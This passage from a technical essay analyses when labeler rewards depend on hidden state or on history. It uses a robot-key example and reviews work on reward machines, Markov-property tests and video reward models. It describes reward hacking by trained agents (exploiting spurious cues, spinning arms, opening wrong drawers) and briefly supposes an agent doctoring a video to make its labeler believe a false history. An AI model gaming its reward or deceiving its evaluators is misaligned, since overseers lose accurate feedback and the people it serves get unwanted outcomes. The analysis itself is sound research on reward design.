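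They compared their method with one based on hidden Markov models and one based on integer programming, using episodes from an agent that moved at random.

| Grid | Episodes | Tree merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 275 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 500 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 6,000 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

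On the middle grid, their method was at least 1,400 times as fast as either alternative. They left out the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, saying that its running time and quality depend on how the search is tuned.

In a larger experiment, mixing up the two dependencies made the learned reward machine much larger. On a random 25 × 25 grid, the full method found a transition machine with 7 nodes and a reward machine with 2. (The paper's results list 2, but its discussion gives 3.) When Wu and colleagues skipped the step that attaches the transition machine's node to the observations, the reward machine grew to 15 nodes with 10,000 episodes and to 218 nodes with 1,000. With the smaller dataset, the running time rose from 7 minutes to 7.5 hours. The method also uses two filters to remove uninformative data before learning. With 10,000 episodes, it took 7 times as long without one filter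 and about 16 times as long without the other.

A standard learning agent, given its observation and the nodes of both machines, then converged to the optimal policy on the same grid. These results depend on a deterministic environment, which rules out the unreliable gripper, and on reliable detectors for the relevant events. The recorded episodes also contain the exact reward for every step. A labeler who gives one rating for a whole episode supplies much less information, and the experiments don't show whether the separation would still work with such ratings.

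Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their approach on a task that fails both conditions on the hidden quantity. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random places. If the log shows when the agent reaches the coffee, predicting the reward takes no memory, and all the difficulty is in remembering where the keys are.

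### When the environment or the data change

If the gripper is reliable and the key opens nothing, readings A and B are the same function of the log, but for different reasons. The rule that a visit changes k from 0 to 1 describes how the gripper works on reading A, while the corresponding rule on reading B is part of what the labeler wants. The formula uses δ for both rules, which causes no problems as long as neither rule changes.

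If the gripper wears out and starts failing half the time, the average rating for a trip from the key zone to the treasure drops to 5 on reading A and stays at 10 on reading B. If someone hands the robot a key at the start, a trip straight to the treasure is rated 10 on reading A and 0 on reading B. The reward machine that fitted all the old data predicts 10 for the first trip and 0 for the second. On reading A, both predictions are wrong, even though the labeler's objective hasn't changed.

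Changing the policy threatens the equivalence less than changing the gripper does. Both conversions cover every possible episode in the unchanged environment, so the equivalence holds even if the agent behaves quite differently from the recorded robots. But a reward model learns only from recorded episodes. If a robot can drop the key and the log would show it, the two readings disagree about episodes in which this happens. Recordings without any drops can't reveal the disagreement, and the trained agent may still drop the key. If data collectors see more than the log contains, the learned reward also depends partly on their habits.

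### Memory for another purpose

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three machines for the cookie domain, each of which gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise. If the log records when the agent eats a cookie, a machine with no memory predicts the reward perfectly, but it does not help the agent find the cookie.

A three-node machine is enough for the best possible behaviour. The agent presses the button, looks in the blue room, eats the cookie if it is there, and otherwise goes to the green room. The perfect machine needs a fourth node because it must also predict what the agent will see if it looks in the green room first. The amount of memory the same task requires thus depends on whether the memory is used to predict rewards, guide an agent or predict observations.

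The difference between guiding an agent and predicting observations also matters when the agent's memory is learned. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) study environments where both the next observation and the reward can depend on the entire history. Their agent keeps a compact memory, updates it at each step from its last action and the new observation, and chooses its next action from the memory alone. Training adjusts the update rule and the policy together to increase the total reward. On five tasks, this generally did better than two methods that train a memory of comparable size to predict observations. Kar and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is only an intermediate goal and may require a larger memory than good control does.

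Their notation treats hidden state and order-dependent objectives alike by writing the reward as a function of the history so far. An agent that maximises expected reward in a fixed environment loses nothing by this. However, their agent receives actual rewards from the environment while it learns, whereas an agent trained on a reward model receives only what the model has learned from labels.

In Early and colleagues' experiments, agents given the true rewards but no hidden state performed poorly. Agents given both the rewards and the memory of the best recurrent reward model performed almost as well as agents given the true hidden state, and did better on two of the five tasks. The spectator condition explains why memory learned from labels can help so much. If the hidden quantity affects only the reward, then memory that is sufficient for the labels, together with the logged state, is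 also sufficient for control. In the toilet example, an agent trained this way would have no record of the key.

A designer may also need to decide whether the agent should act on a dependence that the model has found. In a footnote, Early and colleagues ask whether an agent trained on biased ratings should maximise them with or without the bias, and they leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise. That question arises only if the hidden quantity is in the labeler's mind. If it is in the environment, like a key in a robot's gripper, there is no bias to correct. So by the paper's own account, where the hidden quantity is located can affect what the agent should do.

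### Does a large enough state make every objective Markovian?

One could object that the distinction disappears if the state includes the complete history, because any reward that depends on history is then a function of the current state.

This is correct, and it need not add much to the state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) combines several objectives with different discount factors by adding one number per objective to the state. This number is the objective's weight, which is multiplied at each step by the ratio of the objective's discount factor to the combination's. If the objective's factor is 0.9 and the combination's is 0.95, the objective has 58 per cent of its original weight after ten steps.

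But the variable that makes reading B Markovian differs from a key because it is correct only if it accurately records the past. Somebody can put a key into the gripper of a robot that has never been near the key zone, or take one out, whereas the robot has to go to the key zone to have visited it. If the robot had never gone there and an engineer overwrote the memory cell that stores "visited", the reward model would output 10 at the treasure. The labeler, who watched the episode, would still rate it 0.

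A harder version of the objection starts from the labeler's memory of the visit, which is physically stored in her brain. If the state includes her brain, as Early and colleagues' remark about a larger environment suggests, then the record of the visit is part of the present state. One can even change that record independently by showing her a doctored video.

This makes the objective Markovian by changing what it rewards. An agent that could alter the video would now earn 10 by making her believe it had visited the key zone. Under reading B, she wants the visit itself. The two objectives agree only while her memory is accurate. The formula of Early and colleagues can't represent the difference, because it computes h from the log and doesn't allow for a false memory.

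### The equivalence that survives

Suppose that, in a fixed environment with a fixed log, the hidden quantity starts at a known value, each later value is a function of the previous value and the logged step, and the quantity never influences the rest of the environment. Then a per-step reward that uses the hidden quantity and a history-dependent reward that uses only the log can assign the same total to every possible episode. When they do, they give the same ratings, the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same expected return for every policy that acts on the log, so the best of these policies are also the same.

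If the quantity is random but does not influence later events, the equality holds for each policy's expected return but not for individual ratings or comparisons. If the log determines the quantity but the quantity influences later events, the ratings still match, but the memory that predicts them may hold too little information for an agent to choose its actions. None of these results extends to a changed environment.

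Within these limits, Early and colleagues are right, and more data of the same kind would not help a designer choose between the readings. The choice still matters when somebody plans to replace the gripper, add a sensor or put the treasure behind a locked door.

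## How to tell the two cases apart

Readings A and B are equivalent only under strict conditions, which real recordings often violate. Pickups fail, robots drop things, and hidden facts affect what the log records later. Three of the tests below check existing recordings for such irregularities, and the other three create them by experiment.

Published studies cover only the test that predicts the next observation. Those discussed below used simulated environments and medical records, without labels from people. The other five tests are proposals for work with human labelers, and their numbers are calculations from the key example. Unless stated otherwise, pickups succeed in 80 per cent of visits and the labeler sees everything.

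### Identical logs, different labels

Suppose the labeler marks each recording good or bad and hits the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. The designer collects pairs of runs whose logs are identical from start to finish and counts how often the two runs get different labels. To measure label noise, the designer also asks the labeler to label some recordings twice and counts how often her two labels differ.

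On reading B, the log determines the correct label, so two runs with the same log differ only through slips. That happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent of pairs, which is also how often she contradicts herself. On reading A, a trip from the key zone to the treasure gets a good label with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Two such trips get different labels in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35 per cent of pairs. If q is the pickup rate and e is the rate of slips, the disagreement on reading A is

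2e(1 − e) + 2q(1 − q)(1 − 2e)²

where the first term is the noise and the second comes from the hidden gripper.

To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂ with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation for the number of pairs of each kind is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.354 and 0.095, this gives 37, so the designer needs 37 pairs of runs and 37 recordings labelled twice, or 148 labels in total. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent takes 50 of each.

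Low disagreement is weak evidence for reading B, because reading A also predicts 9.5 per cent disagreement if the gripper never fails. If the gripper fails in 2 per cent of visits, disagreement rises only to 12.7 per cent, and the designer needs about 1,530 pairs of each kind to detect the difference.

High disagreement can mislead too. A labeler who recognises a recording may repeat her earlier answer from memory, which makes the designer underestimate the noise in her labels. The designer also underestimates it if she labels both copies in one sitting but the separate runs on different days, because her mood then varies only between the runs. Spacing the copies as far apart as the runs helps with both problems. The log must also cover the whole episode. If it starts after some robots have already left the key zone, identical logs will get different labels on reading B as well.

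Identical logs are rare when positions are continuous. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same actions with a new random seed, so the robot follows the same path but the pickup may turn out differently. Without a simulator, the designer can use the error of a recurrent model as a rough substitute. If good labels are coded as 1 and bad ones as 0, the lowest possible squared error on these trips is 0.048 on reading B and 0.177 on reading A, half the disagreement rate in each case. A model whose error stays far above 0.048 may lack a hidden fact, or it may just be a bad model.

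### Predicting the next observation

If the key is heavy and slows the robot down, its effect appears in the logged positions, whereas a visit that matters only to the labeler has no such effect. To check for this difference, the designer can train two models to predict the next observation, one from the current observation and action and the other from the whole history, and then train another such pair to predict the label. If using the whole history improves only the label predictions, the cause may be reading B or a hidden fact that affects only the label. If it improves both kinds of prediction, the log probably omits something about the environment.

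Both models need the current action as an input. Without it, the history can help predict an agent's next position even when nothing is hidden, because a trained agent may head for the treasure only after visiting the key zone. When the action is included, the history adds nothing to the prediction in this case.

#### A significance test

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether the current observation and action are enough to predict the next observation. A forward model predicts a function of the next observation from the current step. A backward model predicts a function of an earlier step from the step that followed it. The test multiplies the two prediction errors and averages the products over the data. If the current step contains everything relevant (the Markov property), the forward error is unrelated to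 the past, so the average should be near 0. Under this property, the average stays near 0 even if only one of the two models is accurate. The test repeats the calculation for many functions and time gaps and compares the largest average with what chance would produce.

One of their simulations uses a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent listens 20 times before opening a door, and each time it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7. If the first two sounds both come from the left, the next one comes from the left with probability 0.64. If the first comes from the right and the second from the left, that probability is 0.50. The latest sound is the same in both cases, so the earlier sound gives extra information about the next one.

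Combining the last few sounds into one larger observation doesn't solve the problem, because no finite number of sounds settles where the tiger is. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that with at least 100 episodes the test rejected the Markov property almost every time for observations that combined up to seven steps. (The survey puts the accuracy of listening at 85 per cent, the original paper at 70.)

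Shi and colleagues also applied the test to hourly records of blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The test rejected the Markov property when the state covered one, two or three hours, but not four. An insulin policy based on four hours of data also had the best estimated return. Both results would make sense if food and insulin act over several hours, because a single hour's readings would then leave out part of the patient's condition.

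The test's guarantee assumes that each action in the data depends only on the current observation, so it doesn't cover data from agents with a memory or operators who can see inside the gripper. The method allows the observation to include the reward, but a designer who wants to separate readings A and B should leave the reward out, because a reward that depends on the key zone violates the Markov property under both readings.

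Shi cautions that the 2020 test sometimes rejects the Markov property too often when it holds, and considers the p-values from a later version more reliable. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes that version, which uses a generative network to model the distribution of the next observation. Both versions can miss some violations even with unlimited data.

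#### Two estimates of the same value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, compare two ways to estimate the expected return that follows an observation. One averages the returns that actually followed it. The other adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which is valid only if that observation contains everything relevant. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the two estimates. (Lambda is a setting that moves smoothly from the second method, at 0, to the first, at 1.)

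Suppose half the robots start in the key zone and half in an empty corner, and all of them go through a hallway to the treasure. The reward is 10 for those that started in the key zone and 0 for the rest. The average return is 10 from the key zone, 0 from the corner and 5 from the hallway. The step-by-step method also gives the hallway a value of 5, but it then passes this value back to both starting points, so its estimate is 5 too low for the key zone and 5 too high for the corner.

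Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is 0 for every MDP. They also prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy in a given environment, almost all policies do. However, the discrepancy can be 0 under every policy even when the agent needs a memory. In one such environment, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they match and down if they don't. Every observation there has an expected return of 0, so the two estimates always agree. Giving the agent one bit of randomly chosen memory almost always reveals the discrepancy.

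The hallway calculation gives the same result whether the labeler rewards the key or the visit. The discrepancy combines predictions of rewards and observations, so it can't separate readings A and B on its own. A designer could replace the labeler's reward with a logged event, such as 1 for reaching the treasure. Both estimates are then 1 everywhere in the example. But if the treasure is behind a locked door, only robots from the key zone get in, so the averages are 1 and 0 while the step-by-step method gives 0.5 for both. Here too, the agent must choose its actions from the current observation alone, because otherwise its own memory could cause the difference.

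#### Separate memory lengths

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines separate memory lengths for rewards and transitions. The reward memory length is the smallest number of recent observations needed to predict the expected reward as well as the whole history does. The transition memory length is the equivalent number for predicting the next observation. Ni, Ma and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs no more memory than the larger of the two.

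For a key that affects only the reward, the transition memory length is 1, while the reward memory length can be almost the whole episode. If the key is heavy and the robot is always moving, the robot's last two positions show whether it is carrying the key, so the transition memory length rises to 2 and the reward memory length falls to 2.

These lengths don't separate the readings when the key affects only the reward. They can also mislead a designer who stores each rating as a reward at the end of the episode. Ni and colleagues show that a reward given only at the end can have a memory length equal to the whole episode, even if it is a sum of per-step rewards that don't depend on anything earlier. This is because the total depends on every step. They also give no practical way to measure the lengths, which they estimated by hand from task descriptions, and they describe automatic calculation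 as an open problem.

#### A score for history dependence

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) measures how much history improves prediction. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the forest's errors, one from the current step and one from the last three steps. The score is the fraction by which the longer history reduces the squared error.

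In CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, hiding the velocities raised the score from 0 to 0.42. An agent that saw only the current positions earned 43 points out of 500, while one that also saw the previous two observations earned all 500. But the score was 0.42 only with recordings of a trained agent and fell to 0.002 with random actions, so a designer whose recordings come from early in training could conclude that nothing is missing from the observations.

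Mysore also added sensor noise that carried over from one step to the next. The score should have risen as the noise became more persistent. It rose in 7 of 16 combinations of environment and algorithm but fell in 8, apparently because the forest had fitted the noise pattern. The method has no formal guarantee on its error rates. The experiment also shows that a faulty sensor can make history useful for predicting the next observation, even when no labeler is involved.

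Even a reliable positive result does not show whether the labels depend on what is missing. To check, a designer can model transitions first, as Wu and colleagues do with their transition machine, by training a memory only to predict observations. If the earlier history still improves label prediction when this memory is also an input, the missing fact about movement does not fully explain the labels.

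### Adding a sensor

A designer who suspects a particular hidden fact can log it and check whether history still helps. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's true location to the observations, the test's rejection rate fell to about the level expected by chance.

Suppose the designer adds a sensor that records what the gripper holds when the robot reaches the treasure. The same four kinds of episode occur equally often, with ratings of 0 or 10 and no slips. The lowest possible mean squared errors are as follows.

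| Labeler | Per-step model, no sensor | Per-step model, with sensor | Recurrent model, no sensor | Recurrent model, with sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reading B | 6.25 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

On reading B, the sensor halves the per-step model's error, from 6.25 to 3.1, even though the labeler doesn't care what the gripper holds. A full gripper proves that the robot went to the key zone, so it works as an imperfect record of the visit. A designer who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the labeler cares what the gripper holds and that a better sensor would remove the remaining error.

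The recurrent model distinguishes the two cases more clearly, because the sensor lowers its error only on reading A. Its input already includes the visit, so the sensor can help only by adding information missing from the log. If the gripper never fails, this difference disappears. The recurrent model then makes no errors even without the sensor, and the sensor lowers the per-step model's error to 0 on both readings.

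A variable that only summarises the log can also make history unnecessary. In the tiger problem, a running count of the sounds from the left minus those from the right would restore the Markov property, as the tiger's location does, but would add no new information about the room. The designer should therefore try to predict the new variable from the old log. If the prediction is perfect, adding the variable can't show whether the labeler cares about the present or the past. In the gripper example, only the failed pickups provide useful evidence, and they make up 5 per cent of all episodes if the robot goes on to the treasure.

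A sensor that makes no difference doesn't establish reading B either, since the designer may have logged the wrong thing.

### The same state by different routes

The designer can arrange failed pickups instead of waiting for them. One robot goes to the key zone, has its key removed, and goes on to the treasure. Another goes straight to the treasure with an empty gripper. In a second pair, both robots arrive with a key, but one got it from the key zone and the other from an engineer.

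| Route to the treasure | Gripper on arrival | Reading A | Reading B | Labeler who wants both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the key zone | Key | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Through the key zone | Empty | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Straight there | Key | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight there | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes a labeler who wants the robot to have the key and to have fetched it itself. Her objective is non-Markovian, but her labels on ordinary recordings would look like those of a labeler on reading A, because every robot in them that has a key has visited the key zone.

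The ratings in the table are based on the assumption that nothing on the way to the treasure earns points. If passing through the key zone might earn some, the designer also needs ratings of robots that take the same two routes but then turn away from the treasure. The designer can then check whether reaching the treasure adds the same amount after both routes. A labeler who only makes comparisons can choose between reaching the treasure and turning away, once after each route.

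This test needs far fewer labels than the search for identical logs. Suppose the labeler judges five recordings of robots that went to the key zone and arrived with nothing, again with a 5 per cent chance of a slip each time. The majority of her answers will support the wrong reading about 0.1 per cent of the time, if her slips are independent and nothing except reaching the treasure can earn a good label.

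The labeler must know that the robots' states match. Otherwise, she may guess that the robot from the key zone has the key and rate it higher for that reason. A panel beside the video could show what each robot holds. But an emphatic panel may make her think she should judge only the present state, and if she cares about the visit to the key zone, she might then suppress that preference. The designer can reduce this risk by describing the panel neutrally and showing it to every labeler, including those who rate unmatched episodes.

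Removing the key is also an event that the labeler may dislike. Both robots in a pair should therefore stop at the same point for the same inspection, whether or not the engineer changes anything. In a simulator, the designer can copy the complete state from one run to the other.

With a real robot, the designer may overlook a difference in state. Suppose an ink pad in the key zone marks the robot's wheels, and the labeler wants the robot to arrive with inked wheels so that it leaves tracks around the treasure. This is a Markovian objective about hidden state. If the designer equalises only the grippers, the difference in the robots' wheels will make the objective look like reading B. Copying the full state in a simulator avoids this error even if nobody has thought of the ink.

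If a labeler still rates matched states differently, her labels depend on the past, but this doesn't show that she would want them to. Someone whose ratings follow the peak-end rule will also rate the same state differently after different routes.

### Changing what the labeler sees

The designer can separately vary how much of the environment and how much of the episode the labeler sees. The labeler watches either a video or an animation drawn from the log, which shows the robot's position but not its gripper. Either one can cover the whole episode or only the arrival at the treasure.

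Suppose a robot visits the key zone, fails to pick up the key and goes on to the treasure. Suppose also that the labeler knows how common each kind of episode is and, when she can't tell which kind she is seeing, gives the average rating of the episodes that fit what she sees.

| What the labeler sees | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Full video, whole episode | 0 | 10 |
| Full video, arrival only | 0 | 1.7 |
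| Log animation, whole episode | 8 | 10 |
| Log animation, arrival only | 4 | 5 |

On reading A, switching from the video to the animation changes her rating, while shortening the video makes no difference. On reading B, the reverse is true. From the short video, she can still judge whether the robot visited the key zone a little better than by plain guessing, because an empty gripper makes a visit less likely. Of the robots that reach the treasure with an empty gripper, one in six has been to the key zone.

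The predictions are less clear if every pickup succeeds. On reading B, a labeler who sees a key in the short video can infer the visit and give 10, as she would on reading A. If she doesn't infer it, she gives a lower rating, so the result depends on her reasoning as much as on her objective.

If the instructions say to judge only what the clip shows, as they did for the Atari games, a labeler on reading B might give the short video 0 because it shows no visit, or she might ignore the visit altogether. The animation may also bore or confuse her, which would change her ratings for reasons unrelated to the gripper. Nobody should see the same episode in both versions, since she may remember what the other version showed. The designer can instead assign the versions at random and compare average ratings across many episodes.

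This test is particularly useful for detecting labelers who guess. If the log records the gripper but the camera doesn't show it, the designer can add the gripper to the animation. A labeler who had been guessing, and giving every trip from the key zone an 8, will then start to rate trips with a full gripper differently from trips with an empty one, while a labeler on reading B will keep giving every trip a 10.

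### Changing the gripper

The last test keeps the logged sequence and changes the hidden mechanism behind it. The designer replays the actions from recorded trips with a gripper that fails 50 per cent of the time instead of 20. The logged path stays the same, but fewer robots arrive with the key. The labeler watches the new videos without being told which gripper was used.

If each label is either good or bad and 5 per cent of labels are wrong, the share of good labels falls from 77 to 50 per cent on reading A and stays at 95 per cent on reading B. By the same formula, detecting the fall takes about 46 trips with each gripper. Disabling the gripper completely would lower the share to 5 per cent, so a few trips would be enough.

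The designer should assign the grippers at random rather than rely on old records from robots that happened to have worse ones. In an example from Gasse and colleagues, wealthy patients receive a treatment because they can afford it, but they also have a healthier lifestyle, so the treatment appears to work better than it does. A laboratory that had fitted its best grippers to its newest robots could make the same mistake, because the labeler might prefer the newer robots.

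An unchanged rating is informative only if the labeler can see the gripper or has been told about the change. Otherwise she will go on assuming that 80 per cent of pickups succeed. The result also means little if the designer has changed the wrong mechanism. In the ink pad example, making the gripper worse doesn't affect the ratings, even though the labeler cares about hidden state.

The replay test doesn't work for a heavy key, because a robot that fails to pick it up moves faster, which changes its log. If the designer keeps only the replays whose logs still match, they will all have the same pickup result as the original, leaving no difference to compare. The next-observation test suits this case better because it relies on the pickup result affecting the log.

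### What the results rule out

The table lists the expected result of each test for nine possible causes, given enough data and a labeler who makes the inferences described above. The added sensor and the replay concern the gripper.

| Cause | Extra disagreement between identical logs? | History helps predict the next observation? | Gripper sensor removes the need for history? | Ratings differ after matched states? | What changes the rating: view or length? | Worse gripper lowers ratings? |
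|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A, pickups sometimes fail | Yes | No | Yes | No | View | Yes |
| Reading A, pickups never fail | No | No | Yes | No | Neither | Yes |
| Reading A, heavy key | No | Yes | Yes | No | Neither | Log changes too |
| Reading B, pickups sometimes fail | No | No | In part | Yes | Length | No |
| Reading B, pickups never fail | No | No | Yes | Yes | Neither | No |
| Wants key and visit, pickups sometimes fail | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | View | Yes |
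| Wants inked wheels, pickups never fail | No | No | Yes | No | Neither | No |
| Guesses what is in a logged gripper | No | No | No, already logged | No | View | Log changes too |
| Peak-end rule | No | No | No | Yes | Length | No |

Only the matched-state test separates reading A from a labeler who wants both the key and the visit. In the ordinary data, every robot that has a key also fetched it, and making the gripper worse lowers both labelers' ratings in the same way. The test requires giving a key to a robot that never went to the key zone.

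The matched-state test is also the only one that separates reading B from the wish for inked wheels when pickups never fail. In the ordinary data, the visit, the key and the ink always occur together. The gripper experiment changes only the key, so the visit and the ink still occur together. A designer who knew about the ink could log it or remove the pad. The matched-state test doesn't require knowing about the ink, but the designer must be able to copy the full state.

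No test in the table distinguishes an order-dependent objective from the peak-end rule in every case, but the designer can show the labeler two of her ratings, explain what happened at each moment, and ask whether she still wants the ratings to differ.

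## What goes wrong in reward design

When the labeler reacts to a variable missing from the log, the designer can add it. If no sensor can record it, the designer can estimate a belief about it, as Zolnouri and Cayci do, and average the reward over that belief. When the labeler cares about earlier events, both the reward model and the agent need a memory of them. For the key, the designer can either include the gripper's contents in the inputs to a per-step reward, or use the two-node reward machine for reading B and give its current node to both the reward model and the policy.

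Designers easily forget that the agent may need a memory too. In the lamp example, a robot without one fell short even with a perfect reward model. But sometimes only the reward model needs a particular sensor. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon, using comparisons that a program generated from the task's true reward. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When it couldn't, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. A designer can therefore fit a sensor to the gripper in the laboratory and leave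 it off the finished robots.

The agent may still gain from having the sensor. On reading A, if pickups succeed 80 per cent of the time and each return to the key zone costs 1, a robot that can detect an empty gripper goes back only when the gripper is empty and earns 9.75 on average. Without the sensor, the best plan is to always visit the key zone twice, which earns 8.6 on average.

### Rewarding the visit instead of the key

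Suppose a designer faces reading A but diagnoses reading B. The labeler rewards arriving with the key, but the designer builds a machine that rewards having visited the key zone. All the recorded robots drove to the middle of the zone, where pickups succeed 80 per cent of the time. The designer fits the machine's reward for reaching the treasure to the ratings of those trips and gets 8, which is correct on average for them.

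The designer then trains an agent with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Driving to the middle of the zone takes ten more steps than brushing its edge, and either route moves the machine to "visited". The model therefore predicts a return of 8 − 1 = 7 for the middle and 8 for the edge, so the agent learns to brush the edge. The gripper rarely reaches the key from there, so pickups succeed only 10 per cent of the time and the true return is 1 rather than the predicted 8. The trained agent earns 6 points less per episode than the recorded behaviour.

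Adding labels for the new trips doesn't fix this machine. With equal numbers of middle and edge trips, the best single reward it can assign to both is 4.5, so the agent still prefers the edge because it is closer. A recurrent model that receives exact positions could learn to tell the trips apart, but it would do so by learning where pickups tend to succeed. If someone then fits a gripper that fails half the time, the model will still predict 8 for a trip through the middle, even though such trips now have an average rating of 5.

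With a gripper sensor, the reward is 10 for arriving with the key, regardless of the robot's route or gripper. Without a sensor, a designer who models the belief has to measure the new pickup rate but needs no new labels. An engineer who checks the gripper after each of 100 trial pickups can estimate a rate near 50 per cent to within about 10 percentage points, so the predicted reward is within about 1 point of the true value.

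### Adding sensors when the labeler cares about the route

The opposite mistake occurs under reading B, when the labeler wants the robot to have visited the key zone but the designer adds a gripper sensor and keeps a per-step reward. In the earlier comparison of sensors, the change lowered the mean squared error from 6.25 to 3.1, which looks like progress. The fitted model has a baseline of −1.25 per episode and adds 2.5 for visiting the key zone, 8.75 for reaching the treasure with a key, and 2.5 for reaching it without one.

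If there is a spare key next to the treasure, a robot that skips the key zone and picks up the spare gets a predicted return of −1.25 + 8.75 = 7.5. If the detour to the key zone reduces the return by 3, even a detour that ends with a key in the gripper has a predicted return of only 10 − 3 = 7. The agent therefore takes the spare key and gets 0 from the labeler, who would have valued the detour at 7 after that reduction. The model's prediction also doesn't depend on the order of events. It is 10 for a robot that takes the spare key to the treasure first and visits the key zone afterwards, but the labeler gives that robot 0 as well.

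A designer who still suspects hidden state may add a battery gauge. The error will probably fall again, because the detour drains the battery and a low charge is a sign of the visit. But the agent can produce the same charge by driving in circles. Each added sensor describes the approved end state in more detail, and the agent can still look for other ways to reach it. It would have been simpler to add one bit of memory that records whether the visit happened.

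### Extra inputs and spurious cues

Logging and remembering everything can make a reward model worse, because each extra input is another variable that may happen to correlate with the labels. Tien and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach a target and varied how many irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, the reward model received. The trained arm performed worse as the number of these inputs increased. High speed was slightly more common in the better recordings, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

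A history contains many more variables that can match the labels by chance than a single step does. Ten yes-or-no facts recorded over 100 steps give 1,000 possible cues. With ten labelled episodes, a purely random cue has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching every label or contradicting every label, so on average about two of the 1,000 cues will appear to predict the labels perfectly. With 20 labelled episodes, the chance that any cue does is about 1 in 500.

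More labels don't separate the real cause from a cue that accompanies it in every recording. If trips through the key zone last 60 steps and direct trips last 30, a recurrent model can fit reading B by counting steps. An agent trained on this model may wait in a corner for 30 steps and then go straight to the treasure, a trip the labeler scores 0. The designer needs labelled recordings of direct trips with pauses to rule out step counting.

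*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors reward confusion, in which a reward model depends on a misleading correlation. In their feeding task, Tien and colleagues found one that persisted even with 52,326 training comparisons. Most recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward the lowest possible signed distance between spoon and mouth, rather than closeness. It therefore gave extra reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The model matched the labels on 98 per cent of comparisons not used in training, but a robot trained with it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for one trained with the true reward.

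These experiments mostly concern inputs from the current step, so they are indirect evidence about long histories. In one task that does depend on the past, a robot scratching an itch has to move its point of contact far enough from the previous one without pressing too hard. The reward model received the relevant facts, including some from the step before, but the robot trained with it almost never succeeded. More data and a larger network didn't solve the problem. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

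That result favours naming the relevant events over letting a network search the history for them. A reward machine uses named events, and it can't count steps unless the designer gives it a way to. However, someone has to choose the right events and build detectors for them. The machine that treated the edge and the middle of the key zone as one event could not learn to distinguish them.

### Robots judged on video

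Many recent robot reward models are large pretrained networks that compare camera images with a written instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists each model's inputs. Hume gets an image and the robot's action, VLAC gets a pair of images, and RynnValue gets a video. A pair of images can show that a drawer is now open, but not whether the robot first waited for permission.

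Longer inputs can reveal how much time has passed, which a reward model may use in place of progress. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes training without manual labels by treating later frames of a successful video as closer to the goal. A model trained this way can score well by estimating how long the video has been running, if its input reveals that. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, use the same kind of label for real videos, but they also play stretches of video backwards and give each reversed frame the lower score of the earlier moment it shows, so that progress falls as time passes.

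Their model receives the first frame, a window of recent frames and its own previous score. The previous score serves as a simple memory, but it can carry an error forward, so the team sometimes withheld it during training. Robots that learned from this model alone mastered 24 of 40 new tasks, while those trained with other leading models mastered fewer than 10. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the memory or the reversed clips. It also doesn't test a preference about the order of events. For the simulated videos, the team calculated progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal, so the memory mainly helps the model infer the current state of the scene.

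The length of an episode can also reveal its label, because a simulator that stops as soon as the robot succeeds produces shorter recordings of successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) avoids this by letting every episode run to its time limit. In one of its tasks, the policy uses a camera on the gripper while the reward model uses an external camera, which is another case of giving the reward model information that the agent lacks.

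*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can increase good and bad behaviour together. The team trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores eight frames of video. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points. When the team instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 per cent of trials before training to 24 per cent after training with Robometer.

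Their explanation uses a standard result for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. With β for the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces each episode with

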